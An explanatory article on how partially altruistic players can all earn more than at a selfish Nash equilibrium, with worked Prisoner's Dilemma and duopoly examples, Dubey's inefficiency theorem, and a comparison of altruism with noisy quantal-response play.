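# Why partially altruistic play can raise every player's payoff above the Nash equilibrium, and when it does not

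## What is partially altruistic play, and what is it compared with?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as his own. Two firms deciding how much to produce are in a game, and so are housemates deciding whether to clean the kitchen. Game theorists usually start by assuming that each player cares only about his own result. In partially altruistic play, players also put some weight on the others' results, though less than on their own. Such players can sometimes get more for themselves than selfish players would. Huang (2009), in *A Constructive Generalization of Nash Equilibrium for Better Payoffs and Stability*, describes how everyone can yield a little and end up with more.

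### The selfish baseline

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* describes a version in which two players each lay a card face down, either "cooperate" or "defect". A banker then turns both cards over and pays out points. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
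| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional names and letters: the temptation T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any two-player game of this form is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S.

A player's best response is the action that gives him the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defecting gives him 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So a selfish player's best response is to defect, whatever the other player does.

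A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, in which each action is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own action. The only equilibrium here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point. Both would get 3 if they cooperated, but that requires both to change their actions at once.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually simple because each player has one action that is best whatever the other does. In most games, a player's best action depends on what the others do, and there may be several equilibria. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between their actions.

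### The altruism weight

Write $x_i$ for player $i$'s material payoff, meaning what he actually receives. A player with altruism weight $a$ chooses his action to maximise

$$u_i = x_i + a\sum_{j\neq i} x_j ,$$

his own payoff plus $a$ times the sum of everyone else's. With $a = 0$ he is selfish. With $a = 1$ he is impartial, and is simply maximising the total. Partial altruism is everything in between, and a negative weight is spite. One way to read the number is as a price: a player with $a = 0.5$ will give up a point of his own whenever doing so brings the others more than two.

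The idea is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) considered two parties bargaining over a contract, where many settlements are possible and self-interest doesn't single one out. In a footnote, he supposed that the parties have some sympathy with each other's interests. Party X, whose own utility is P, would then aim (at least in a "calm, effective moment") to maximise P + λΠ, where Π is the other party's utility and λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy", equivalent to the altruism weight. Edgeworth concluded that as sympathy grows, the range of possible settlements shrinks from both ends until only the one with the greatest total utility remains. Because the range runs from one party's favourite settlement to the other's, sympathy rules out both the best and the worst settlements for each party.

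Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, uses the same weight and notes that it also appears in biology. In the theory of kin selection, an animal's inclusive fitness is its own fitness plus each relative's fitness multiplied by how closely the two are related. The multiplier is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings, which gives a sense of how large $a$ might be. In economics, Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, applies the weight to the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with a separate value for each player. The weight is a deliberately crude description of concern for others, and it leaves out aversion to unequal shares and responses to other people's intentions.

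The weight $a$ applies to the other players' payoffs, not to their utilities, which also include their concern for others. With two players, weighting utilities instead leads to the same choices. Suppose each player puts weight $b$, between 0 and 1, on the other's utility, so that $u_1 = x_1 + b\,u_2$ and $u_2 = x_2 + b\,u_1$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $(1-b^2)\,u_1 = x_1 + b\,x_2$. This is the original formula with $a = b$, apart from a constant multiplier that doesn't affect any choice.

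### Points received and satisfaction felt

Once a player cares about others, each outcome has two values for him, his material payoff and the utility he maximises. The values for the Prisoner's Dilemma above are as follows.

| Own action, other's action | Material payoff | Utility, a = 0.2 | Utility, a = 0.5 | Utility, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
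| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The claim that partial altruism can make everyone better off is about material payoffs. It would mean little if it were about utility, which can rise even when nobody acts differently. For example, if two players have $a = 0.2$, defecting still gives each of them more utility than cooperating, whether the other cooperates (5 versus 3.6) or defects (1.2 versus 1). Both therefore defect and receive 1 point each, as two selfish players would, yet each one's utility is 1.2, or 20% higher. The same inflation occurs in any game with positive payoffs. If $n$ players all have the same weight $a$, the sum of their utilities is $1 + a(n-1)$ times the sum of their material payoffs, whatever they do.

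Now take $a = 0.8$. Cooperating is the best response both to cooperation (5.4 against 5) and to defection (4 against 1.8), so both players cooperate. Each player's utility is 5.4, but we compare the points they receive, which are 3 each, with the 1 point each that a selfish pair receives. Both players therefore gain even if we place no value on the satisfaction they get from each other's points.

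Each altruist in this example plays a best response given his own preferences, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences. Without qualification, "the Nash equilibrium" means the one that selfish players reach. The comparison is between a group in which everyone has weight 0.8 and a group in which everyone has weight 0. Milchtaich says explicitly that different weights represent different groups or societies, and that his model is not suited to finding out how one altruist fares among people unlike him.

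The word "payoff" causes some confusion because many game theorists use it for a player's overall preferences, including concern for others. In that sense, an altruist who cooperates isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But altruism alone doesn't prevent these dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that people who rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they hadn't. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* makes the same point about altruists, noting that some situations are Prisoner's Dilemmas for partial altruists and others are for pure altruists.

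Two players who care only about each other can do worse than two selfish players. Swapping the two numbers in every cell of the points table gives an example. Players who care only about each other now have the same incentive to defect that selfish players had in the original table, so they both defect and get 1 point each. Two selfish players would cooperate in the swapped table and get 3 each. Caring only about the other player lies beyond $a = 1$, because one's own payoff still counts in full at that weight. Milchtaich and most others who use the weight stop at 1.

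### A gain for everyone and a gain in the total

In the middle case, $a = 0.5$, the best response to a cooperator is to defect (5 versus 4.5), but the best response to a defector is to cooperate (2.5 versus 1.5). There are therefore two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. In both, total welfare (the sum of all material payoffs) is 5, up from 2 under mutual defection, but the cooperator's material payoff is 0, down from 1.

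A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, and it is strict if every player gains. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a strict Pareto improvement, but going to one-sided cooperation isn't a Pareto improvement, even if it raises the total payoff, because the lone cooperator is worse off.

The same game has a third equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability 2/3. Each then averages about 2.56 points, which is a gain for both. When the players are identical and equally concerned for each other, whether everyone benefits depends on which equilibrium they reach.

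Much of the mathematical work on altruism in games is about players' total cost or payoff. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, for example, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) study the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. They count only the costs players actually bear and leave out the altruistic part, which avoids the inflation described above. But the total cost can fall while one player's cost rises, so a result about totals doesn't by itself show that every player gains. The two standards coincide when all players are in the same position and act alike, because each player's payoff is then the total divided by the number of players.

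Mutual cooperation doesn't always give the highest total payoff. It does in the example, where two cooperators collect 6 points together and a defector and a cooperator collect 5. If T were 7, a defector and a cooperator would collect 7, and two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 each from steady cooperation. Hashidate excludes such cases by assuming 2R > T + S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly weaker condition, 2R ≥ T + S, which some authors include in the definition of the game.

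### Other ways of writing the same weight

Papers define the altruism parameter in different ways, so its values can't be compared directly. They can be compared once each is converted to the ratio of the weight a player puts on another player's payoff to the weight he puts on his own. Only this ratio matters, because multiplying a player's whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change his choices.

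Chen and colleagues have each player minimise (1−α) times his own cost plus α times the social cost. When the social cost is the sum of everybody's costs, a player's own cost appears in both terms and gets weight (1−α) + α = 1, while every other player's gets α, so $a = \alpha$. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use α differently, adding α times total welfare to the player's own payoff. His own payoff then has weight 1 + α and each other player's has weight α, which gives $a = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. At α = 1, the first formula is fully impartial, but the second gives $a = 1/2$ and does not reach impartiality at any finite α.

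A third version comes from research on learning agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share $s$ of its reward and split the rest equally among the other $n-1$. Each agent then holds a stake of $s$ in its own reward and $(1-s)/(n-1)$ in each of the others', so

$$a = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s}.$$

Keeping everything gives $a = 0$, and keeping $1/n$ gives $a = 1$, since all the agents then receive the same team reward. Keeping a given share between these two gives a smaller weight in a larger group. For example, an agent that keeps 80% of its reward has a weight of 0.25 in a pair but about 0.04 in a group of seven.

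The table includes two more versions that Apt and Schäfer collect from the literature. The last column shows the same attitude, $a = 0.25$ in a group of five, in each notation.

| What the player maximises | Altruism weight a | Setting for a = 0.25, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1−α) × own + α × total | α | α = 0.25 |
| own + α × total | α / (1+α) | α = 0.33 |
| (1−δ) × own + δ × sum of the others | δ / (1−δ) | δ = 0.20 |
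| (1−β) × own + β × group average | β / (n − (n−1)β) | β = 0.625 |
| s × own + (1−s) × average of the others | (1−s) / ((n−1)s) | s = 0.50 |

In the last row, agents who share rewards actually transfer points to each other. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) explicitly describes this as redistribution, not altruism. Suppose two players each keep 80% of their points and give the rest to the other, and one cooperates while the other defects. Before the transfer, the cooperator has 0 points and the defector has 5. Afterwards they have 1 and 4, so the cooperator does no worse than under mutual defection. A cooperating altruist with the equivalent weight of 0.25 faces the same incentives but ends with 0 points. The formula therefore converts incentives correctly, but it gives the final payoffs only when the transfers cancel out, as they do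 when everyone earns the same.

### Caring, and expecting something back

A concession is a move away from a player's selfish best response that benefits someone else. So far, a player has made concessions because he cares about the other player, but he might also make them because he expects a return. If the same two people will meet again, a selfish player can cooperate today to keep the other cooperating tomorrow. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, copies the partner's move from the previous round.

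Partially altruistic play can look identical to self-interested cooperation in a repeated game. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment at the Rand Corporation in 1950, they had two colleagues play the game one hundred times, and the colleagues did not always defect. Nash commented that this was not evidence against defecting in a game played once. By the same reasoning, it was not evidence that the players cared about each other.

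Concern for others also works differently from repetition. It changes what a player wants, so it can affect even a single meeting between strangers, and at $a = 0.8$ it removed mutual defection from the list of equilibria. Repetition changes the consequences of a player's actions without changing what the player wants. As Willis and colleagues point out, it can add cooperative equilibria but does not remove the bad ones.

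Most real relationships involve both altruism and the expectation of a return, and the two don't always reinforce each other. A player who cares a little about his partner is less tempted to defect, so a smaller expected return is enough to keep him cooperating. But he may also be reluctant to punish a partner who defects, because punishment hurts someone whose payoff he values, and a partner who knows this has less reason to cooperate.

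## Why can small concessions by everyone beat a Nash equilibrium?

When a player is already doing the best he can for himself, a slight change in his behaviour barely lowers his own payoff, but it may raise someone else's a good deal. If everyone makes such a change, each player loses a little from his own and gains more from the others'. The effect is easiest to see in games where players choose an amount, such as how much to produce, rather than one of two actions.

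### Two firms that each produce a little less

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price falls as they make more of it. If they make $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, each unit sells for $12-q_1-q_2$. Firm 1's profit is

$$x_1 = q_1(12-q_1-q_2).$$

As firm 1 raises its output, its profit changes at the rate $12-2q_1-q_2$. A selfish firm adjusts its output until this rate is zero, because at any other rate it could earn more by making slightly more or slightly less. The rate is zero for both firms when each makes 4 units, so this is the Nash equilibrium. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

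If firm 1 cuts its output to 3.9, the price rises to 4.10 and firm 1 earns 15.99, a loss of 0.01. Firm 2 still sells 4 units and earns 16.40, a gain of 0.40. If both firms cut to 3.9, the price rises to 4.20 and each earns 16.38.

| Size of the cut | Profit of a firm that cuts alone | Profit of its rival | Profit of each if both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.99 | 16.40 | 16.38 |
| 0.5 | 15.75 | 18.00 | 17.50 |
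| 1 | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 10 |

A cut of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the firm's profit by $\varepsilon^2$ and raises its rival's by $4\varepsilon$. The rival therefore gains 40 times what the firm loses when the cut is 0.1, but only 4 times when it is 1. If both firms cut by $\varepsilon$, each earns $16 + 4\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2$. This profit is highest at a cut of 1 and falls back to the selfish level of 16 at a cut of 2. With larger cuts, both firms earn less than if they had stayed selfish.

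The firms don't need to agree on a cut if they care about each other. With altruism weight $a$, firm 1 maximises $(q_1 + a q_2)(12-q_1-q_2)$. When both firms make 4 units, this changes at the rate $-4a$ as firm 1 raises its output, so the firm wants to cut back however small $a$ is, as long as it is above zero. In the equilibrium between two such firms,

$$q = \frac{12}{3+a}, \qquad \text{profit of each} = \frac{144(1+a)}{(3+a)^2}.$$

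| Altruism weight a | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.50 | 16.875 | 28.125 |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 5.14 | 17.63 | 23.51 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

Profit rises until $a = 1$, but the early increases in $a$ add the most. A weight of 0.2 gives 44% of the available gain, and a weight of 0.5 gives 82%.

The last column shows why competition authorities disapprove of firms making concessions to each other. Buyers' surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they paid. The firms' concessions make every player better off only because the buyers aren't counted as players. When the weight goes from 0 to 0.2, the two firms together gain 1.75 and the buyers lose 3.875.

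If the firms also cared about the buyers, the result would reverse. With a weight of 0.2 on both the rival's profit and the buyers' surplus, each firm makes about 4.29 units. The buyers' surplus rises to 36.7 and each firm's profit falls to 14.7. Total welfare rises, but the firms are worse off because the buyers have no move in this game and so can't concede anything in return.

### The general argument

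Write $s_i$ for player $i$'s action. An equilibrium is interior if no player is at the limit of what he can choose. At an interior equilibrium with smooth payoffs, $\partial x_i/\partial s_i = 0$ for every player, because otherwise he would move. If player $i$ changes his action by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the payoffs change by approximately

$$\Delta x_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 x_i}{\partial s_i^2}\,\varepsilon^2, \qquad \Delta x_j \approx \frac{\partial x_j}{\partial s_i}\,\varepsilon .$$

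Player $i$'s loss from a small concession is second-order in the size of the concession, while player $j$'s gain is first-order. Halving the concession halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so a small enough concession always helps player $j$ more than it hurts player $i$. This requires only that $\partial x_j/\partial s_i$ isn't zero, meaning that player $i$'s action matters to player $j$ at the margin.

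When two players each choose one number, both gain if each moves slightly in the direction that helps the other. With three or more players, this is less obvious, because a move that helps one player may hurt another. In *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, Dubey (1983; journal version 1986) proved that some combination of small changes still nearly always benefits everyone. He showed that in games with smooth payoffs, an equilibrium can generally be efficient (have no Pareto improvement) only if at least one player is at a corner of his set of options. The exceptions are coincidences that an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs would remove.

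The proof uses a table with one row per player, listing how fast his payoff changes with each player's action. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, some combination of small changes raises every payoff. At an interior equilibrium, each player's entry for his own action is zero. If there are two players and each chooses one number, the rows are $(0, b)$ and $(c, 0)$, and one is a multiple of the other only if $b$ or $c$ is zero. With more players, a row can be a weighted sum of the others for other reasons, but Dubey showed that this happens only by coincidence.

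He illustrates the theorem with a game that he credits to J. D. Rogawski. Each of two players picks a number between 0 and 1. Each has an ideal pair of numbers, and his payoff is minus the squared distance between that pair and the pair they pick. For example, one flatmate might control the heating and the other the music volume. The first would like both at 0.2, and the second would like both at 0.8. If each acts selfishly, the first sets the heating to 0.2, the second sets the volume to 0.8, and each has a payoff of −0.36. If the first then turns the heating up to 0.21, he loses 0.0001 and his flatmate gains 0.0119. If they set both the heating and the volume to 0.5, each has a payoff of −0.18. Their selfish choices would be efficient only if they wanted the same heating or the same volume.

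Dubey's theorem doesn't imply that altruists will find the combination of changes that helps everyone. A player who puts equal weight on all the others responds to the sum of his effects on them. He will make a small move that gives one player 2 and takes 1 from another, and the second player loses unless the others' concessions make up for it. The players' reactions to one another can also shift the equilibrium in a direction that makes them worse off. Milchtaich gives an example of a duopoly with a different demand curve, in which mutual concern lowers both firms' profits at one of the two equilibria.

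The simple altruism weight limits the argument less than it might seem. Milchtaich points out that more complicated kinds of concern often look like a fixed weight when the concern is weak. The argument depends on weak concern, since the difference between the loss and the benefit from a concession is greatest when the concession is small.

### Games with nothing to gain together

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no change of behaviour can benefit both. The first-order gain disappears too. If $x_2 = -x_1$ and player 1's payoff is flat in his own action, player 2's payoff is flat in it as well. Concern for the other player doesn't even change how they play, because

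$$u_1 = x_1 + a x_2 = (1-a)\,x_1,$$

and a player who maximises $(1-a)x_1$ makes the same choices as one who maximises $x_1$, for any $a$ below 1. Two chess players who are fond of each other, but still care more about their own result, should play the same moves as two who aren't.

There is also nothing to gain when the equilibrium is already efficient. If nobody's action affects anyone else, each person's selfish choice is also right for the group. If both flatmates wanted the heating and the music as high as they would go, they would choose 1 and 1, and no other settings would be better for either of them. This equilibrium is at a corner and stays efficient if their tastes shift slightly, which is why Dubey's theorem makes an exception for corners.

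Small concessions can fail even when all the players could do better, because the obstacle may be coordination rather than selfishness. Suppose two people each choose one of two meeting places. They get 6 each if they meet at the first, 8.5 each if they meet at the second, and 1 each if they miss each other. Meeting at the first place is an equilibrium. Both would prefer to meet at the second, but a player who switches alone lowers both payoffs by 5. Since their payoffs are always equal, an altruist who gives the other player's payoff weight $a$ maximises $(1+a)$ times his own payoff, and so behaves exactly like a selfish player.

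### When even the first step has a cost

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope of a player's payoff with respect to his own strategy is not zero at the equilibrium. Small concessions are possible if each player can choose a probability of cooperating. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players choose the lowest possible probability, zero, at equilibrium. A player who starts cooperating with probability $\varepsilon$ loses $\varepsilon$ on average, because he gets 0 instead of 1 whenever he cooperates with a defector. The other player gains $4\varepsilon$. A smaller concession reduces the loss and the gain in the same proportion, so the ratio of gain to loss stays at 4 to 1.

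If both players cooperate with probability $\varepsilon$, each averages $1 + 3\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$. At a probability of 0.1 that is 1.29, so small concessions by both still leave both better off. But it takes more altruism to produce these concessions than it did for the firms. A player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other gains 4, which he will do only if his altruism weight is at least 0.25. A weight of 0.2 therefore had no effect on behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it raised the firms' profits.

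At other corners, a concession lowers the player's own payoff by more than it raises the other's. If the only favour each player can do lowers his own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 1, two players who both do the favour each end up 1 worse off. The flatness argument guarantees a gain at an interior equilibrium, but whether players gain at a corner depends on the payoffs.

Kinks and jumps in the payoffs have a similar effect. In Bertrand price competition, buyers all go to the cheapest seller, so a seller who charges a cent more than his rival loses all his customers. *On the generic inefficiency of differentiable market games* (1985) shows that smooth market games are inefficient in general, and that nearly all efficient competitive market games have jumps or kinks like those in Bertrand competition.

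### Huang's "less selfish" players

Huang's account of everyone yielding a little sounds like the argument above, but his model works in another way. Each player works out what each action would earn him on average, given how the others are playing, and chooses action $s$ with probability

$$\Pr(s) = \frac{x_i(s)^k}{\sum_{s'} x_i(s')^k}.$$

Huang calls the power $k$ the selfishness level. Suppose one action would earn the player 3 and another 1. With $k = 1$ he takes the better action 75% of the time, with $k = 2$ he takes it 90% of the time, and with $k = 4$ almost 99%. At $k = 0$ he chooses at random, and as $k$ grows without limit his play approaches his best response. Huang proves that an equilibrium exists for every $k$.

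This rule does not use other players' payoffs. Huang says a player needs to know only his own payoffs and the others' strategies. A player with a low $k$ pursues his own payoff, as a selfish player does, but less effectively.

Huang's first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two selfish players get 2 each, and at $k = 1$ each gets about 2.4, an increase of 20%. Cooperating, even by mistake, always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If both players cooperate with probability $p$, each therefore averages $2 + p$, and solving Huang's equation for $k = 1$ gives $p = 0.39$.

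The highest average payoff Huang's rule can produce in this game is 2.5, at $k = 0$, where players ignore the payoffs entirely and cooperate half the time. Lowering $k$ is not the same as becoming less selfish, because two players with an altruism weight above 0.5 would cooperate every time and get 3 each.

In his second example, two players each choose one of six actions. If they match, both get 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8 or 8.5, depending on the action, and if they don't, both get 1. Huang ran the game 300 times at each of several powers. The average payoff was about 7.7 at $k = 100$, which is close to best-response play, and it rose to 7.9 at $k = 4$. It then fell to 6.9 at $k = 2$ and to 2.1 at $k = 1$. (Huang also gives 7.725 as the average for exact best-response play. That looks like a slip, since the six payoffs average 7.25 and the variance he reports fits 7.25.)

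The small rise at $k = 4$ probably occurs because the players settle on the better actions more often. Within any one of the six equilibria, errors only lower payoffs. Two players who have settled on the first action average about 5.96 at $k = 4$ instead of 6. At $k = 1$, players match only about 17% of the time, roughly as often as if they picked at random. Real altruism would have no effect here, for the same reason as in the meeting-place game.

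A third example has 50 actions in place of two or six, and 121 players in place of two. Each player has about six neighbours, and the payoff from each pair of actions is a random number between 0 and 1. Huang repeated the exercise with larger groups, changing the number of actions and neighbours as well. These are the average totals for the whole group:

| Power k | 121 players | 601 players | 1,001 players |
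|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (best response) | 601 | 11,766 | 30,274 |
| 30 | 619 | 12,014 | 30,677 |
| 20 | 623 | 11,899 | 30,360 |
| 10 | 458 | 10,276 | 27,988 |

In the smallest group, the total rises by about 4% and then falls to 24% below where it started. The largest gains in the larger groups are about 2% and 1%. The rise is still notable because when Huang had the 121 selfish players find a million equilibria, the best one totalled 621.5, slightly less than the average at $k = 20$. Selfish players stop at the first arrangement that no player wants to leave on their own, even if it's a poor one, and some noise seems to keep them from getting stuck there.

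We can't tell from these totals whether each of the 121 players gained. Huang suggests that everyone could benefit if a welfare system shared out the larger total. He also emphasises that less selfish groups are more stable, meaning their results vary less from run to run, and his table supports that. But the variation disappears at $k = 10$, where all three groups are worst off.

Another of his examples fits the flatness argument better. In a game with five actions each, the only Nash equilibrium has both players randomising, with average payoffs of 4 and 3. At $k = 7$ both gain, getting 4.76 and 3.25. When a player randomises in equilibrium, all the actions he uses give him the same average payoff, so he can shift between them without losing anything as long as the other player doesn't react. In this game the second player could always play his fourth action, still get 3, and raise the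 first player's average from 4 to about 5.5. Dubey's theorem covers this case too, because the corners in a finite game are the strategies that involve no randomising. An equilibrium in which everyone randomises is therefore almost always inefficient. A random error can happen to help the other player in this way, but an altruist would do it on purpose.

### Random errors and deliberate concessions

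Economists had already studied behaviour like that of Huang's players as a model of imperfect decision-making. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the quantal response equilibrium in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In this model, players choose better actions more often than worse ones and expect the others to do the same. As their errors shrink to zero, the model approaches a Nash equilibrium. Huang's formula is one version of this model. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) give the same power rule in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* and trace it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959.

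The more common version is the logit rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to $e^{\lambda x}$, where $x$ is its expected payoff and $\lambda$ is the player's precision. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, apply it to a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 12, 7, 4 and 0. At a precision of 0.4, each player cooperates about 15% of the time, which raises each player's average payoff from 4 to about 4.6. Under either rule, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate less than half the time, because defecting is the better action and noisy players still choose the better action more often.

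The two rules differ in what happens when the payoffs change scale. Huang assumes that all payoffs are positive "without loss of generality", since one can always add a constant to make them so. Adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing for a selfish player, or for an altruist, whose utility rises by the same amount for every action. But as Goeree and colleagues point out, it changes all the choice probabilities under the power rule. In Huang's Prisoner's Dilemma at $k = 1$, giving both players 10 extra points whatever they do raises their rate of cooperation from 39% to 48%, and giving them 100 extra points raises it to almost 50%. The players care about each other as much as before and give up the same number of points by cooperating, but those points are now a smaller share of the total.

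This may be a realistic description of how people make mistakes. Goeree and colleagues observe that people are unlikely to make a 25-cent error when choosing between pennies and often make one when hundreds of dollars are at stake. But this property means that $k$ can't measure selfishness. The logit rule has the opposite property, since adding a constant to the payoffs doesn't affect it but rescaling them does (*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, 2013). The choice of rule can reverse a prediction. According to *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, adding sellers to a market lowers the average price under the power rule but can raise it under the logit rule.

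Changing the value of the gift separates noise from concern for the other player more directly. In Huang's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gets 2. Suppose the other player gets only half a point instead. The two players are now better off if both keep their points, and any two players with an altruism weight below 1 would do so. Huang's players at $k = 1$ still give 35% of the time, because their choices don't depend on what the other player receives, and each ends up with about 1.82 points instead of 2.

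In the example of the two firms, small deliberate cuts in output raise profits, but random errors lower them. Suppose each firm means to make 4 units but makes 3 or 5 with equal chances, independently of the other. Over the four possible combinations, a firm earns 18, 12, 20 and 10, an average of 15. Without errors it would earn 16, and if both firms chose 3, each would earn 18. The errors lower average profit because the gain to a firm when its rival makes too little is cancelled by the equal loss when its rival makes too much, while its own errors still move it away from its best response. Random errors help in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a defector can err only by cooperating, which benefits the other player.

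That can also be true in games with many actions, where the effect may be large. In the traveller's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Errors at the minimum can only be upwards, so if each expects the other to make some errors, higher claims become more attractive to both. Goeree and colleagues report that for some versions of the game, the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the maximum claim. Both travellers then do far better than they would if neither made errors, even though both are selfish.

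Sometimes only the total payoff improves. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) describes a two-player game in which the best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff slightly above 1, while a non-equilibrium outcome has a total of 2. Making one player noisier moves the pair closer to that outcome and raises the total above that of any Nash equilibrium, but a higher total doesn't show that both players gain.

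Errors can also come from wrong information. *Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) studies players who each receive a payoff table distorted by random errors, such as software agents that receive their instructions over a faulty connection. Unlike McKelvey and Palfrey's players, who allow for one another's errors, these players believe their tables are correct. The effect on welfare still depends on the game. If the distortion leads one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate, the other gains, whereas in a zero-sum game no distortion can change the total payoff.

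Noise and concern for others can produce the same generous act, so observing the act isn't enough to tell them apart. Goeree and coauthors, writing about contributions to a shared fund, explain that noise should matter most when contributing costs the giver little, while an altruist compares that cost with the benefit to the rest of the group. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) therefore gives the two separate parameters in one model. *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1996) found evidence of both, attributing the apparently excessive giving in its experiment to random variation and a few altruistic players.

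## How much weight on others is enough?

A player will make a concession only if his altruism weight is at least his loss from it divided by the others' gain. For the two firms, any positive weight was enough. When players choose between a few fixed actions, the ratio is a specific number, and a weight below it has no effect.

### Two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cost of cooperating depends on what the other player does. If he cooperates, a player who also cooperates gets R instead of T, and the other gets R instead of S. Cooperating is then a best response if

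$$a \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S}.$$

If the other player defects, a player who cooperates gets S instead of P, and the other gets T instead of P. Cooperating is then a best response if

$$a \ge \frac{P-S}{T-P}.$$

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. If the player's own payoff has weight 1, cooperating therefore requires a weight of at least 2/3 on the other's. When the other player defects, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough.

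Hashidate obtains the same two ratios for players who know each other's weights, then considers players who have to guess them. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, put weight δ on the other player's payoff and 1−δ on one's own, which makes the thresholds $(T-R)/(T-S)$ and $(P-S)/(T-S)$, or 0.4 and 0.2 in this game. Converting with $a = \delta/(1-\delta)$ gives the same 2/3 and 1/4 as before. Their shared denominator makes it easier to see that the order of the thresholds depends only on whether T − R, the temptation to exploit a cooperator, is larger than P − S, the loss from being exploited by a defector.

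### When temptation is larger: one cooperates

With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the temptation is 2 and the loss is 1. Two players with weights below 1/4 both defect, and two with weights above 2/3 both cooperate. Between these values, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Salahshour and Couzin call such players "conditional defectors", because they cooperate with selfish people and defect against altruists. For example, a player with a weight of 0.5 will cooperate with a defector, because that means giving up 1 to give the other player 4, but won't cooperate with a cooperator, because that means giving up 2 to give the other player 3.

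The one-sided equilibria found earlier at a weight of 0.5 therefore exist throughout this range. Each raises the total payoff from 2 to 5 but lowers the cooperator's payoff from 1 to 0.

The players also need to settle which of them will cooperate, and each would rather it were the other. Selfish players don't have this problem, because each can defect without thinking about the other. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) gives the coordination problems that altruism can create as a general objection to the idea that it improves welfare.

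If nothing distinguishes the players, they may end up in the equilibrium where both randomise. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability $p$. Cooperating instead of defecting changes a player's utility by $3a-2$ when the other cooperates and by $4a-1$ when he defects. For the player to be willing to randomise, the average change must be zero:

$$p(3a-2) + (1-p)(4a-1) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{4a-1}{1+a}.$$

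If both cooperate with this probability, each averages $1+3p-p^2$ points.

| Altruism weight a | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 1.44 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.86 |

Both players gain on average at every weight in the range, but individual outcomes vary considerably. At a weight of 0.4, both players cooperate 18% of the time, both defect 33% of the time, and one exploits the other the remaining 49% of the time.

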